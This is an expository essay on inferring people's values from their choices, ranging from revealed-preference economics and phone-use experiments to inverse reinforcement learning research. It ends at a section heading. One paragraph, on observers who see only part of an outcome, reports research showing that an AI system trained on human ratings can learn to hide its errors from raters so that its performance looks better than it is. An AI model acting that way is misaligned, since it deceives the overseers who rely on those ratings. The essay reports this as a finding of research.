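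In another of Sen's examples, the menu carries information. A woman accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would have gone home if he had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because she would have learned something about him from the extra option.

The usual reply is to describe the options more finely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest doesn't contradict herself. But the same method would also remove the contradiction in the choices of the commuter who wasted £4, if a coffee in week 1 and a coffee in week 2 were treated as different goods. The economist has to judge that rudeness matters to the guest and that the week doesn't matter to the commuter. Both judgements seem right, but they rest on knowing what people are like, and the choices alone would fit either description.

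Sen had already raised a deeper objection in 1973, using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both keep quiet than if both confess. Suppose both keep quiet because they think it is the decent thing to do. An observer who assumes that people choose what they prefer will infer that each cares about the other's sentence. But each may care only about his own sentence and be following a rule that helps them both. Sen complained that economists had neglected conversation and introspection as ways of learning what people want. Both would help with the prisoners, though what people say about their motives also needs interpretation.

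### Choices that rest on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. He uses the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead. A life with her is still open to him, so an economist who ignored his mistake would wrongly conclude that he prefers death to that life.

Votes have the same problem in a milder form. Someone whose favourite party has no chance of winning may vote for her second choice to keep out a third, and her ballot looks the same as one from a loyal supporter of that party. Election results from a country with many such voters would understate support for small parties, by an amount that would depend on what voters expected one another to do.

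Economists know about this problem and, as with the commuter's late buses, often assume that people's beliefs are accurate. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a bolder answer in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that economists use "preference" to summarise what people choose and predict what they will choose next, without making claims about what people think or what would make them happy. On this view, Romeo's beliefs are no objection, because economists aren't trying to describe his mind. This position is reasonable for forecasting coffee sales, but it offers little to readers of a value snapshot.

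Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that, with some assumptions about what people care about, choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and a gambler would rather have £9 if the next toss is tails than £10 if it is heads. If she wants more money and doesn't care about the coin itself, she must think that tails is more likely. The coin is fair, so she is wrong. An economist could then advise her to take the bet on heads while still respecting her preferences.

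The conclusion depends on money being worth the same to her however the coin lands. Otherwise, she may choose tails because money is worth more to her when the coin lands that way. This is much harder to rule out for a voucher that pays only when it rains than for a coin, and harder still for most things that people would want a snapshot to cover. A person who avoids a new medical treatment may have misjudged its risks or may object to it on principle, and there is no benchmark like a fair coin to help tell which.

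### Choices that never conflict

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare from choices without first determining people's true objectives. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends this as a way to avoid "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about those objectives and how they lead to choices. He thinks that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties.

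In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count *x* as better than *y* for a person (written *x* P\* *y*) if, roughly, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. When her choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other. Under weak assumptions, the relation contains no cycles. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without overruling some of the person's choices.

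The word "never" applies only within the set of choices that the economist judges relevant to welfare. Suppose the woman with the scrolling log always scrolls when she decides at eleven at night, and always locks her phone when she decides at breakfast. If the economist counts only the breakfast decisions, locking the phone ranks above scrolling, and counting only the night decisions reverses the ranking. If the economist counts both, neither option ranks above the other.

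| Choices that count | What she does in them | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Night and breakfast | Sometimes scrolls, sometimes sleeps | None |
| Breakfast only | Always chooses sleep | Sleep is better |
| Night only | Always chooses scrolling | Scrolling is better |

Counting all her choices avoids taking sides, but it provides no basis for advice. To advise her, someone has to leave out either her choices at night or her choices at breakfast. They could leave out the night choices because tired people are bad at resisting temptation, or the breakfast choices because people find it easy to be virtuous when the sacrifice is hours away. Either reason relies on a *normative assumption*, which selects among explanations that fit her behaviour equally well and which nobody could learn from that behaviour.

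Sometimes the selection is uncontroversial. Americans visiting London often look left before they step off the kerb, although the nearest traffic comes from the right. Nobody takes this as evidence that they want to be hit. An economist can leave those choices out because the pedestrians misperceived their situation, and could check this by asking them which way they thought the traffic was coming. But the check relies on the principle that choices made in error do not count. The principle is a good one and hardly anyone would object to it in this case, but it gives much less guidance about someone who is tired, in love or influenced by an advertisement.

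The rule also handles noisy choices poorly. The phone's owner went to sleep on some nights, so neither option would rank above the other even if only the choices made at night counted. A single early night in a million would have the same effect. Bernheim and Rangel describe their framework as "not universally discerning" and open to "principled refinements". Applying it to a large archive would require many refinements, and these would contain most of the judgements about human nature that the approach was meant to avoid.

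### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists have used real money to test how people judge their own phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the spring of 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time for several months. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

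The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent of the control group's average. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the first three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the next three. The apps seem to be habit-forming, because using them less for a while made people want them less.

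Separately, the researchers gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people could not override a limit at once. The tool was optional, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

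A pure taste for scrolling doesn't easily explain why people would pay to stop themselves. Allcott and colleagues model the conflict by supposing that people plan their use according to a utility *u*(*x*), where *x* is time spent on the apps, but choose at the moment of use as if it were

*u*(*x*) + γ*x*.

The parameter γ measures temptation. The researchers used the experiment to estimate γ and the strength of habits, then calculated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day if γ were zero. They conclude that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This estimate is larger than the direct effect of the limits because giving in to temptation today also strengthens the habit for tomorrow.

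The experiment is good evidence that people's plans and actions differ. The researchers must also assume that the plan is the better guide to what people value before they can call the difference a self-control problem. Suppose, leaving habits aside, that temptation adds $1 an hour to an app's appeal and keeps a user on it for an extra 48 minutes, or 0.8 hours, a day. With the study's straight-line demand, she loses ½ × $1 × 0.8 = $0.40 a day by overusing it. But if the extra appeal is real enjoyment that she fails to foresee when she plans, a limit that prevents the extra use costs her $0.40 a day. The behaviour and the estimate of γ are the same in both cases.

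Other evidence slightly favours the researchers' reading. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment (final sample 1,933), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that people who received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero. If limits and payments had deprived people of something they truly enjoyed, at least some of these measures would probably have worsened. But this evidence comes from questionnaires, so a record of screen time alone would not contain it.

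The effect of self-control problems also varied widely, from less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were not typical of Americans, since only 0.8 per cent of the people who saw the advertisements clicked on them. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

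People can overuse something and still be glad it exists. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms benefit their American users by $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Most of those estimates depend on how much people would have to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays, which may not be the right comparison.

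### Platforms that users would pay to remove

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 about leaving TikTok and Instagram. They first asked users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks. They then repeated the question, telling users to assume that the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave in return for money. Finally, they asked whether the students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, leave together.

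The researchers told students that their answers could have real consequences. For example, the researchers would carry out the joint deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. The last row of the table comes from a separate question in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

| Current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
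| Average payment they require to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they require once others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share who say they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

By the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user. By the other, its presence on campus makes her $24 worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile the two by allowing a platform to harm people who stay off it:

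value of using it while others do = value of its existence − value of staying off while others use it.

Taken at face value, the averages give 55 = −24 − (−79). Being the only one without TikTok would cost the average user $79, so she spends time on it to avoid that loss. Among users who wished the platform they used did not exist, 40 per cent of those on TikTok and 76 per cent of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

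The students could all be perfectly rational, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each prisoner does best by confessing but all would prefer that nobody did. An observer who knew exactly how the students decide and had a complete log of every video they watched still could not learn from the log whether they were glad that TikTok existed, because nobody in it ever chose between a campus with TikTok and one without it. The researchers found out by offering students that choice, which readers of an old archive could not do.

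However, some of the answers could reflect a mistake. Bursztyn and colleagues note that students may correctly expect to be left out if they quit the platform, or may overestimate how much they would miss. If they are overestimating, better information might help them quit without the platform being removed.

The figures need some caution. Only 57 per cent of those who started the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Respondents thought the joint Instagram deactivation had only about a 45 per cent chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The two ways of asking also give different results for TikTok, since 60 per cent of users would pay for everyone to leave but only 33 per cent say they would prefer a world without it. A general dislike of technology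 companies probably doesn't explain the results, because people surveyed with the same method were glad to have navigation apps, and only 5 per cent wanted a world without them.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies apply revealed preference on a huge scale when they rank posts by how likely users are to click, reply or share. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that many designers of recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

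Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this presumption in an audit of Twitter's algorithm in early 2023. They asked several hundred users what they thought of posts the algorithm had selected for them and posts a chronological feed would have shown them. The algorithm showed more posts expressing political anger or hostility towards the other side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from their own side.

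An archivist who had only the clicks would conclude that people in 2023 valued political anger, while one who had only the survey answers would conclude that they did not, and might add that they preferred the company of people who agreed with them. Users may click by reflex and regret it, or they may really want to know what makes their opponents angry and dislike admitting it. The audit clearly shows that the two measures differ, but choosing between them requires a view about when people are at their best.

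### Preferences without reasons

Even a complete and accurate list of someone's preferences might leave out much of what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Values such as health, honesty and beauty are "thick" because they also convey what is good about an option. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment they have to decide.

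The reasons behind a preference matter most when the options are new. Suppose three commuters have identical records and prefer cycling to the bus by the same amount, one to save money, one for her health and one because she likes the river. If someone later invents a free electric taxi, the first will probably want it, the second may not, and the third's choice might depend on its route. Someone who knew only how strongly they preferred cycling would have to guess who would take the taxi.

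One reply is that a reward function can include reasons. It could give separate weights to cost, exercise and scenery, which would then apply to the taxi too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this reply, but they doubt that every value can be turned into a measurable feature in a formula. For example, to judge whether an action is helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it.

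Adding up the weights also assumes that people can always compare one value with another. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better, but that they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make emigrating the better option, and for many people it would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

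A person who cannot rank freedom against security may still have to choose between staying in a country where she has more freedom and emigrating to one where she would have more security. If she stays, an economist who assumes that people choose what they prefer will record that she preferred freedom. The utility function that Afriat's theorem supplies also ranks every pair of options, including those she could not rank. A defender of revealed preference might answer that she made a choice and that any hesitation beforehand does not concern the economist. That answer is adequate for predicting how many people will emigrate, but a later reader who wanted to know how people of her time weighed freedom against security would wrongly conclude that she had a settled view.

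Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which people evaluate their options by several standards, try to combine the results, and then decide. They suspect that decisions alone may reveal too little about those standards. Language models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "helpful", so they might supply approximate meanings for the standards. In the emigrant's case, the record would have to include her letters as well as her plane ticket, and somebody would still have to judge whether the letters gave her real reasons or only the ones she wanted her family to hear.

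## Attempts to infer values and biases together

An observer who wants to help the woman with the phone could write down several planners, pair each one with many possible sets of values, and work out which pairs best explain what she does. The observer then doesn't have to decide in advance whether she is weak at night or too strict with herself at breakfast. Researchers in machine learning have tried this since at least 2015. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any values fit any behaviour when the planner can be anything, so every such method has to favour some planners over others before using the data.

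### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt that used a short list of human failings. It was motivated by people like the smoker who wishes she could quit but smokes every day. A program that treats every mistake as random noise can predict her smoking very well and still infer that she values it.

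Their own program allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a form of present bias in which an outcome delayed by *d* gets the weight 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how strongly the person discounts. A person who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 once the thirtieth day arrives. Such people are called *sophisticated* if they foresee this change of mind and *naive* if they don't.

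The program's input is the routes people take to lunch on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which leads past the farther donut branch, but she stops and eats there. Her choice is hard to explain if she is rational, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted donuts and kept walking if she wanted the café.

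Naive discounting explains it. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a donut 6, with *k* = 1 and delays in minutes. These numbers overstate her impatience, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Where she is | Nearer donut branch | Farther donut branch | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 = 1.5 (3 minutes away) | 6/5 = 1.2 (4 minutes) | 10/6 = 1.67 (5 minutes) |
| At the farther branch's door | – | 6/1 = 6 (0 minutes) | 10/2 = 5 (1 minute) |

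She prefers the café when she sets out, but the donut when she reaches the door. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she knows that on the short route she would end up buying a donut, which is worth only 1.2 to her now. Going to the café by a detour that avoids the shop takes five and a half minutes and is worth 10/6.5 = 1.54, slightly more than the 1.5 she would get from the nearer branch. She takes the detour, which is evidence that she likes the café and that donuts tempt her.

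The program assigns a probability to every combination of values, beliefs, discounting and noise, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that make the observed walk likely. It infers that Alice either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donut.

If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she was heading there because she thought it was open. In that case, her route suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence either way. The program gives a probability for each combination of belief and preference rather than choosing one.

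In the hardest case, the same person eats donuts on two days and takes the detour to the café on a third. A program without discounting infers that she prefers donuts and attributes the café trip to noise. The full program gives only a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, though this rises if the program initially assigns a lower probability to very noisy choices.

Evans and colleagues checked these conclusions against human judgement. They showed one of the two walks to each of 120 people, who knew that the walker's beliefs were accurate and had already seen her choose the café. These people rated temptation the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and a liking for one particular branch more often than temptation. The program's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as this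 second group's.

In the three-day case, 27 of 50 people (54 per cent) thought that the walker preferred the café. Chance could easily produce that split, so it is weak evidence that people agree with the program. But it suggests that many of them were not simply counting meals.

The method can only explain behaviour using the causes on its list. If Alice went into the donut shop because a friend waved from the window, the program would still attribute her behaviour to temptation, false beliefs, taste or noise. The program's agreement with human judges shows that its assumptions about people are similar to theirs, but not that either is right about Alice and Beth, who are invented. Evans and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit when they call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

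### Learning the planner from data

Other researchers modelled further failings, such as risk aversion and mistaken beliefs about the consequences of actions. Each model works only if the researchers guessed the right failing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

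Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the network until its policies match the observed ones. If the network is fixed, the same training can adjust the rewards instead.

Both versions of the method get around the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is not enough on its own, because a network could still learn that people minimise the reverse of what they want. One version therefore also assumes that the observer knows what people wanted in some tasks. It learns how people plan from those tasks, then applies what it learned to the others. The other version assumes that people are close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational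 agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

The experiments used simulated people moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares held rewards or penalties. Some were rational, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve kinds in all. Shah and colleagues scored each method by computing the best plan for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much true reward that plan collected.

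| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people always choose the best option | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, knowing the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting near rational | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row is consistent with the impossibility result, but the unaided method was also the best at predicting behaviour. It predicted 72 per cent of a rational simulated person's moves correctly in mazes with rearranged walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near rational. Results for the biased people were similar. The unaided method also got the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the network had learned to produce the behaviour without making much use of the rewards. An archivist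 who chose the method that predicted best would have picked the one that learned almost nothing about values.

Shah and colleagues were also disappointed by the other results, because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For a rational person, exact planning recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the learning methods recovered about 87 per cent. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. However, their own figures are more favourable to learning when people are noisy. Exact planning recovered only 9 per cent of the reward for people who were noisy but otherwise unbiased. Its average across all twelve kinds of people was 72 per cent, less than either learning method achieved with its aids.

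The simulated biases were also fairly mild. When people had a bias but no noise, assuming they were rational still gave 83 to 88 per cent of the possible reward. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about someone like the phone's owner, who on some accounts picks the worse option on 70 nights out of 100. A method that starts by assuming she is nearly rational would probably infer that she likes scrolling.

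Learning people's biases from tasks with known rewards is safer, if anyone can supply those rewards. Observers could be fairly sure that a chess player wants to win, and learn from her games how she plans. But to use this to infer what she values about sleep, they would have to assume that she makes decisions about sleep the same way she chooses chess moves. Shah and colleagues themselves call this kind of assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

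### Wrong models that do no harm

No list of human biases will ever be complete, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred values. A good fit to behaviour does not rule out this distortion, because a model of noisy rationality can fit any noisy policy and, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, the inferred rewards need not be the person's own.

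Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless under each of two standards. Under the looser standard, an error is harmless if the inferred rewards still make the right policies best. Under the stricter standard, the inferred rewards must also rank all policies correctly.

A model of noisy rationality with the wrong choice precision λ passes both tests, provided that the person's true λ is the same in every situation. An observer who assumes that the commuter's λ is 2 when it is really 1 will infer rewards half their true size, which leaves every ranking the same. But if her λ is twice as high on weekdays as at weekends and the observer assumes it is constant, the inferred differences in reward between weekday options will be twice as large as they should be relative to the weekend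 ones.

By the looser standard, the noisily rational model works for many more kinds of behaviour. The observer will correctly identify the best policy for anyone who gives every action some chance and takes the best ones most often, whatever form the rest of her noise takes. For example, suppose cycling to work is worth 10 to a commuter, taking the bus 2 and walking 0. She cycles 60 per cent of the time, takes the bus 30 per cent and walks 10 per cent, and she would choose her first, second and third options at these rates however large the differences in value between them. The observer will still correctly infer that cycling is best for her.

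| | Cycling | Bus | Walking | Coin flip between cycling and walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards inferred with λ = 1 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The observer correctly finds that cycling is best. But if her bicycle works only half the time and she has to walk when it doesn't, the observer will choose the bus for her, even though she would be much better off risking the bicycle.

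Present bias does not meet even the looser standard, because it can make someone choose the worse option most of the time. If present bias explains the phone log, sleep is worth 0.2 more than scrolling. But an observer who assumed noisy rationality with the correct λ of 5.3 would divide the log-odds of 0.847 by 5.3 and infer that scrolling is worth 0.16 more than sleep.

Skalse and Abate prove that the model in which people always choose the best option is not robust to any misspecification, by either standard. This is a good reason to prefer the noisy model, even for people who seem very competent.

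### Small errors in patience and in the odds

When rewards unfold over time, inferring them also depends on the discount factor δ and the transition law, and the noisy model is sensitive to errors in these too. In 2022 Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who gets either of them wrong may infer rewards with the wrong best policies. By 2024 they had proved that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct rewards, contrary to what they had expected.

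The reason is shaping, in which a later penalty cancels a bonus for entering a situation. The walker can go to the park for a reward of 1 or drive to the mall for nothing. Suppose an observer assumes that she doesn't discount the future (δ = 1) and infers a reward of 1,000 for driving to the mall and −1,000 for leaving it. These cancel, so they fit her behaviour perfectly. If somebody later discovers that her discount factor was 0.99 but keeps the inferred rewards, the penalty shrinks to 990. Driving to the mall then appears to be worth 10, compared with 1 for the park, so a helper would send her to the mall even though the town hasn't changed.

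A more accurate discount factor does not remove the danger. If the true value is 0.999, a bonus and penalty of 10,000 produce the same false preference for the mall. Using the wrong discount factor consistently does not help either, because someone else's true rewards could contain a large bonus and penalty that the observer had missed.

An error in the transition law causes similar problems when rewards depend on outcomes. Suppose the commuter's choices show that the bus is worth 3 to her on average, and the observer believes that 80 per cent of buses are punctual. At least two sets of rewards fit both assumptions.

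| Reward for a punctual bus | Reward for a late bus | Average if 80% are punctual | Average if 79% are punctual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 2.95 |
| 54 | −201 | 3 | 0.45 |

If the true figure was 79 per cent, the rewards in the top row are still nearly right, but those in the bottom row rank the bus below cycling in the rain, which is worth 1 to her.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale where 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition law is wrong by any amount, the usual models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary fairly widely, so observers will often get the discount factor wrong.

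A small error about behaviour can also lead to the opposite conclusion about values. Suppose scrolling is worth 0.02 more than sleep to one person and 0.02 less to another. With λ = 1, the first scrolls on 50.5 per cent of nights and the second on 49.5 per cent. Their values are opposite, but a few hundred nights of data would not be enough to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards has this problem, and that fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't remove it.

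These examples are worst cases. An observer who could rule out rewards as extreme as 1,000 for a drive or −201 for a late bus would avoid both errors. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might help, as long as the limits don't exclude the true ones. Such limits are easier to set for bus journeys than for questions on which some people do have extreme values, such as whether to abandon a religion.

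*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies the same problem under easier conditions. According to Skalse and Abate, it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, and many of its results also require "strong log-concavity". This means, roughly, that the fit gets worse at some minimum rate as one moves away from the best answer, so a small change in the data can move that answer only slightly. But the shaped rewards for the mall fit exactly as well as the true ones, so moving between them doesn't worsen the fit at all.

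Skalse and Abate also object that that work measures errors by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a list far from the original, though the ranking is the same. Swapping rewards of 0.01 for scrolling and −0.01 for sleep barely changes the list but reverses the ranking. A small error by this measure could therefore still lead to the wrong advice.

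### A bias that reveals what someone wants

A bias can make values easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who could go for either of two rewards of different sizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot tell from her behaviour which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

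Suppose the rewards are worth 1 and 4, falling into the hole is worth −20, and the true chance of falling is one half. Going for the larger reward is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 20 = −8, so a rational person stays away. An optimist who thinks the chance of falling is only one in ten expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 from the larger reward and −1.1 from the smaller, so she goes for the larger. An observer who knows how optimistic she is learns which reward she prefers, but one who assumes she is rational would wrongly conclude that she values the larger reward at more than 20, since only then would the risk make sense.

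Beth's detour is informative for a similar reason. Someone who was never tempted by donuts would have taken the short route and revealed nothing about temptation. Biases are therefore a problem mainly when readers of a record don't know which biases people had. A description of how people of the time tended to misjudge risks could help those readers more than many additional years of recorded behaviour.

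### What people noticed and what they could see

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in some cases, this mistake can have catastrophic effects on the inferred rewards. If the record shows that the commuter owned a bicycle but not that someone had stolen it, an observer would take every bus journey as evidence that the commuter prefers the bus.

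People who judge an outcome may have seen only part of it. Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under some conditions, an AI system trained on such people's ratings will learn to make its performance look better than it is, for example by hiding errors from the raters. If the designers know what the raters could see and account for it, the ratings are sometimes enough to work out what the raters wanted, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains. A record of human ratings would therefore need to include what the raters could see.

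People may also see something and pay no attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

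Their model gives each feature of the task its own level of attention. The probability of a movement is proportional to

exp(Σ β*ᵢ* θ*ᵢ* φ*ᵢ*),

where φ*ᵢ* measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θ*ᵢ* is how much the person values it, and β*ᵢ* is how much attention she pays to it. Only the product of β*ᵢ* and θ*ᵢ* affects what she does. A value of 5 with attention of 0.1 produces the same movements as a value of 0.5 with full attention, and when attention is zero, any value fits.

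The robot looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, since people tend to keep what they are controlling fairly constant. It compares this variation with simulations in which an agent either cared about the feature or ignored it. A language model supplies a starting guess about which features matter for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. They report that it recovered people's preferences significantly better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

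The improvement comes from asking people questions and from favourable assumptions. The robot already has a list of features that could matter, and it assumes that once someone is paying attention to a feature, her demonstrations show what she values. This is plausible for a laptop and a cup of coffee, but with subtler values the question itself could suggest to people that they ought to care. Readers of an old record can't question its subjects. They could use the variation to find where the record is ambiguous, but they would have to resolve the ambiguity some other way.

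### Several imperfect people

An observer could set a limit on how much people lose through their mistakes, instead of modelling the mistakes themselves. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with several people who share a goal but differ in skill. Someone specifies a maximum regret for each person, and the method discards every reward function under which any of them would lose more than their maximum.

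Suppose the phone's owner scrolls on 70 per cent of nights, and her doctor says that her choices lose her at most 0.14 a night on average, on some fixed scale. If sleep is better by an amount *g*, she loses 0.7*g* a night on average, so *g* can be at most 0.2. If scrolling is better by *g*, she loses 0.3*g*, so *g* can be at most 0.47. Her own behaviour doesn't settle which is better, but a neighbour with the same values sleeps on 90 per cent of nights.

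| Declared limits on regret | Sleep is better by at most | Scrolling is better by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 for her | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.14 for her, 0.01 for the neighbour | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 for her, 0.14 for the neighbour | 0.014 | 0.033 |

With a strict limit on the neighbour's regret, scrolling can be at most very slightly better than sleep. If the doctor swaps the two limits, the range leans slightly towards scrolling. The behaviour stays the same, and only the doctor's opinion about which of the two people lives well has changed.

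Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of surviving reward functions. They also show that the method can recover the right set even if nobody in the data behaves almost perfectly. This requires each seriously wrong reward function to conflict with the limit on at least one person, so the group's behaviour must be varied enough and the limits must not be too loose. Methods that fit a noise level for each person can fail on the same data, because they tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Experiments with mazes and with fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

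All the guarantees assume that the declared limits are true. If one is too strict, the method may exclude the correct rewards. The method also never excludes the useless answer that every action is equally good, so Kim and colleagues need a further rule to choose among the rewards that remain.

A limit on regret may be easier to supply than a full psychological model. A driving instructor can say that a pupil is nearly as good as an expert without knowing how the pupil thinks, but only because people widely agree on what good driving is. Someone who declares that most people in 2026 lost little by the way they used their phones has already assumed much about what those people value, which is what the inference was meant to find out.

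### Routes from 110 million trips

The most impressive result so far comes from a task of this kind. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their model of route preferences has 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent, and believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

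The gain in quality means that the suggested route more often exactly matches the one people took. This is strong evidence that the model predicts routes well, but weaker evidence that it has found what travellers value. If drivers avoid a fast road because they wrongly believe it is always jammed, a model that also avoids the road scores better. The trip data do not show how the same drivers would have chosen with accurate information.

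Even so, there is good reason to think that following these inferred preferences usually helps people. The traveller has already said where she wants to go, so the most important part of the reward function is known. The map shows nearly all the roads she could take, and traffic data show how long each would take. Drivers who make the same journey every day soon find out when a route is slow, so most of them are probably close to rational about this task. Shah and colleagues needed that assumption when they had no known rewards.

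Mistakes about values also do little harm here. Suppose the model learns that people avoid a certain hill. They may dislike the climb, enjoy the view from the other road, or overestimate how steep the hill is. A suggestion to go round it suits people with either of the first two reasons and delays the rest by a few minutes. Anyone who disagrees can ignore the suggestion, and that choice becomes new data.

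An observer who asks whether people were right to spend their evenings on their phones has little evidence to go on. Nobody recorded what they wanted from the evening, and their options included things that never occurred to them. They may not find out for years whether they chose well, and by then their idea of a good evening may have changed.

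## Using a record to predict or imitate people without inferring their values

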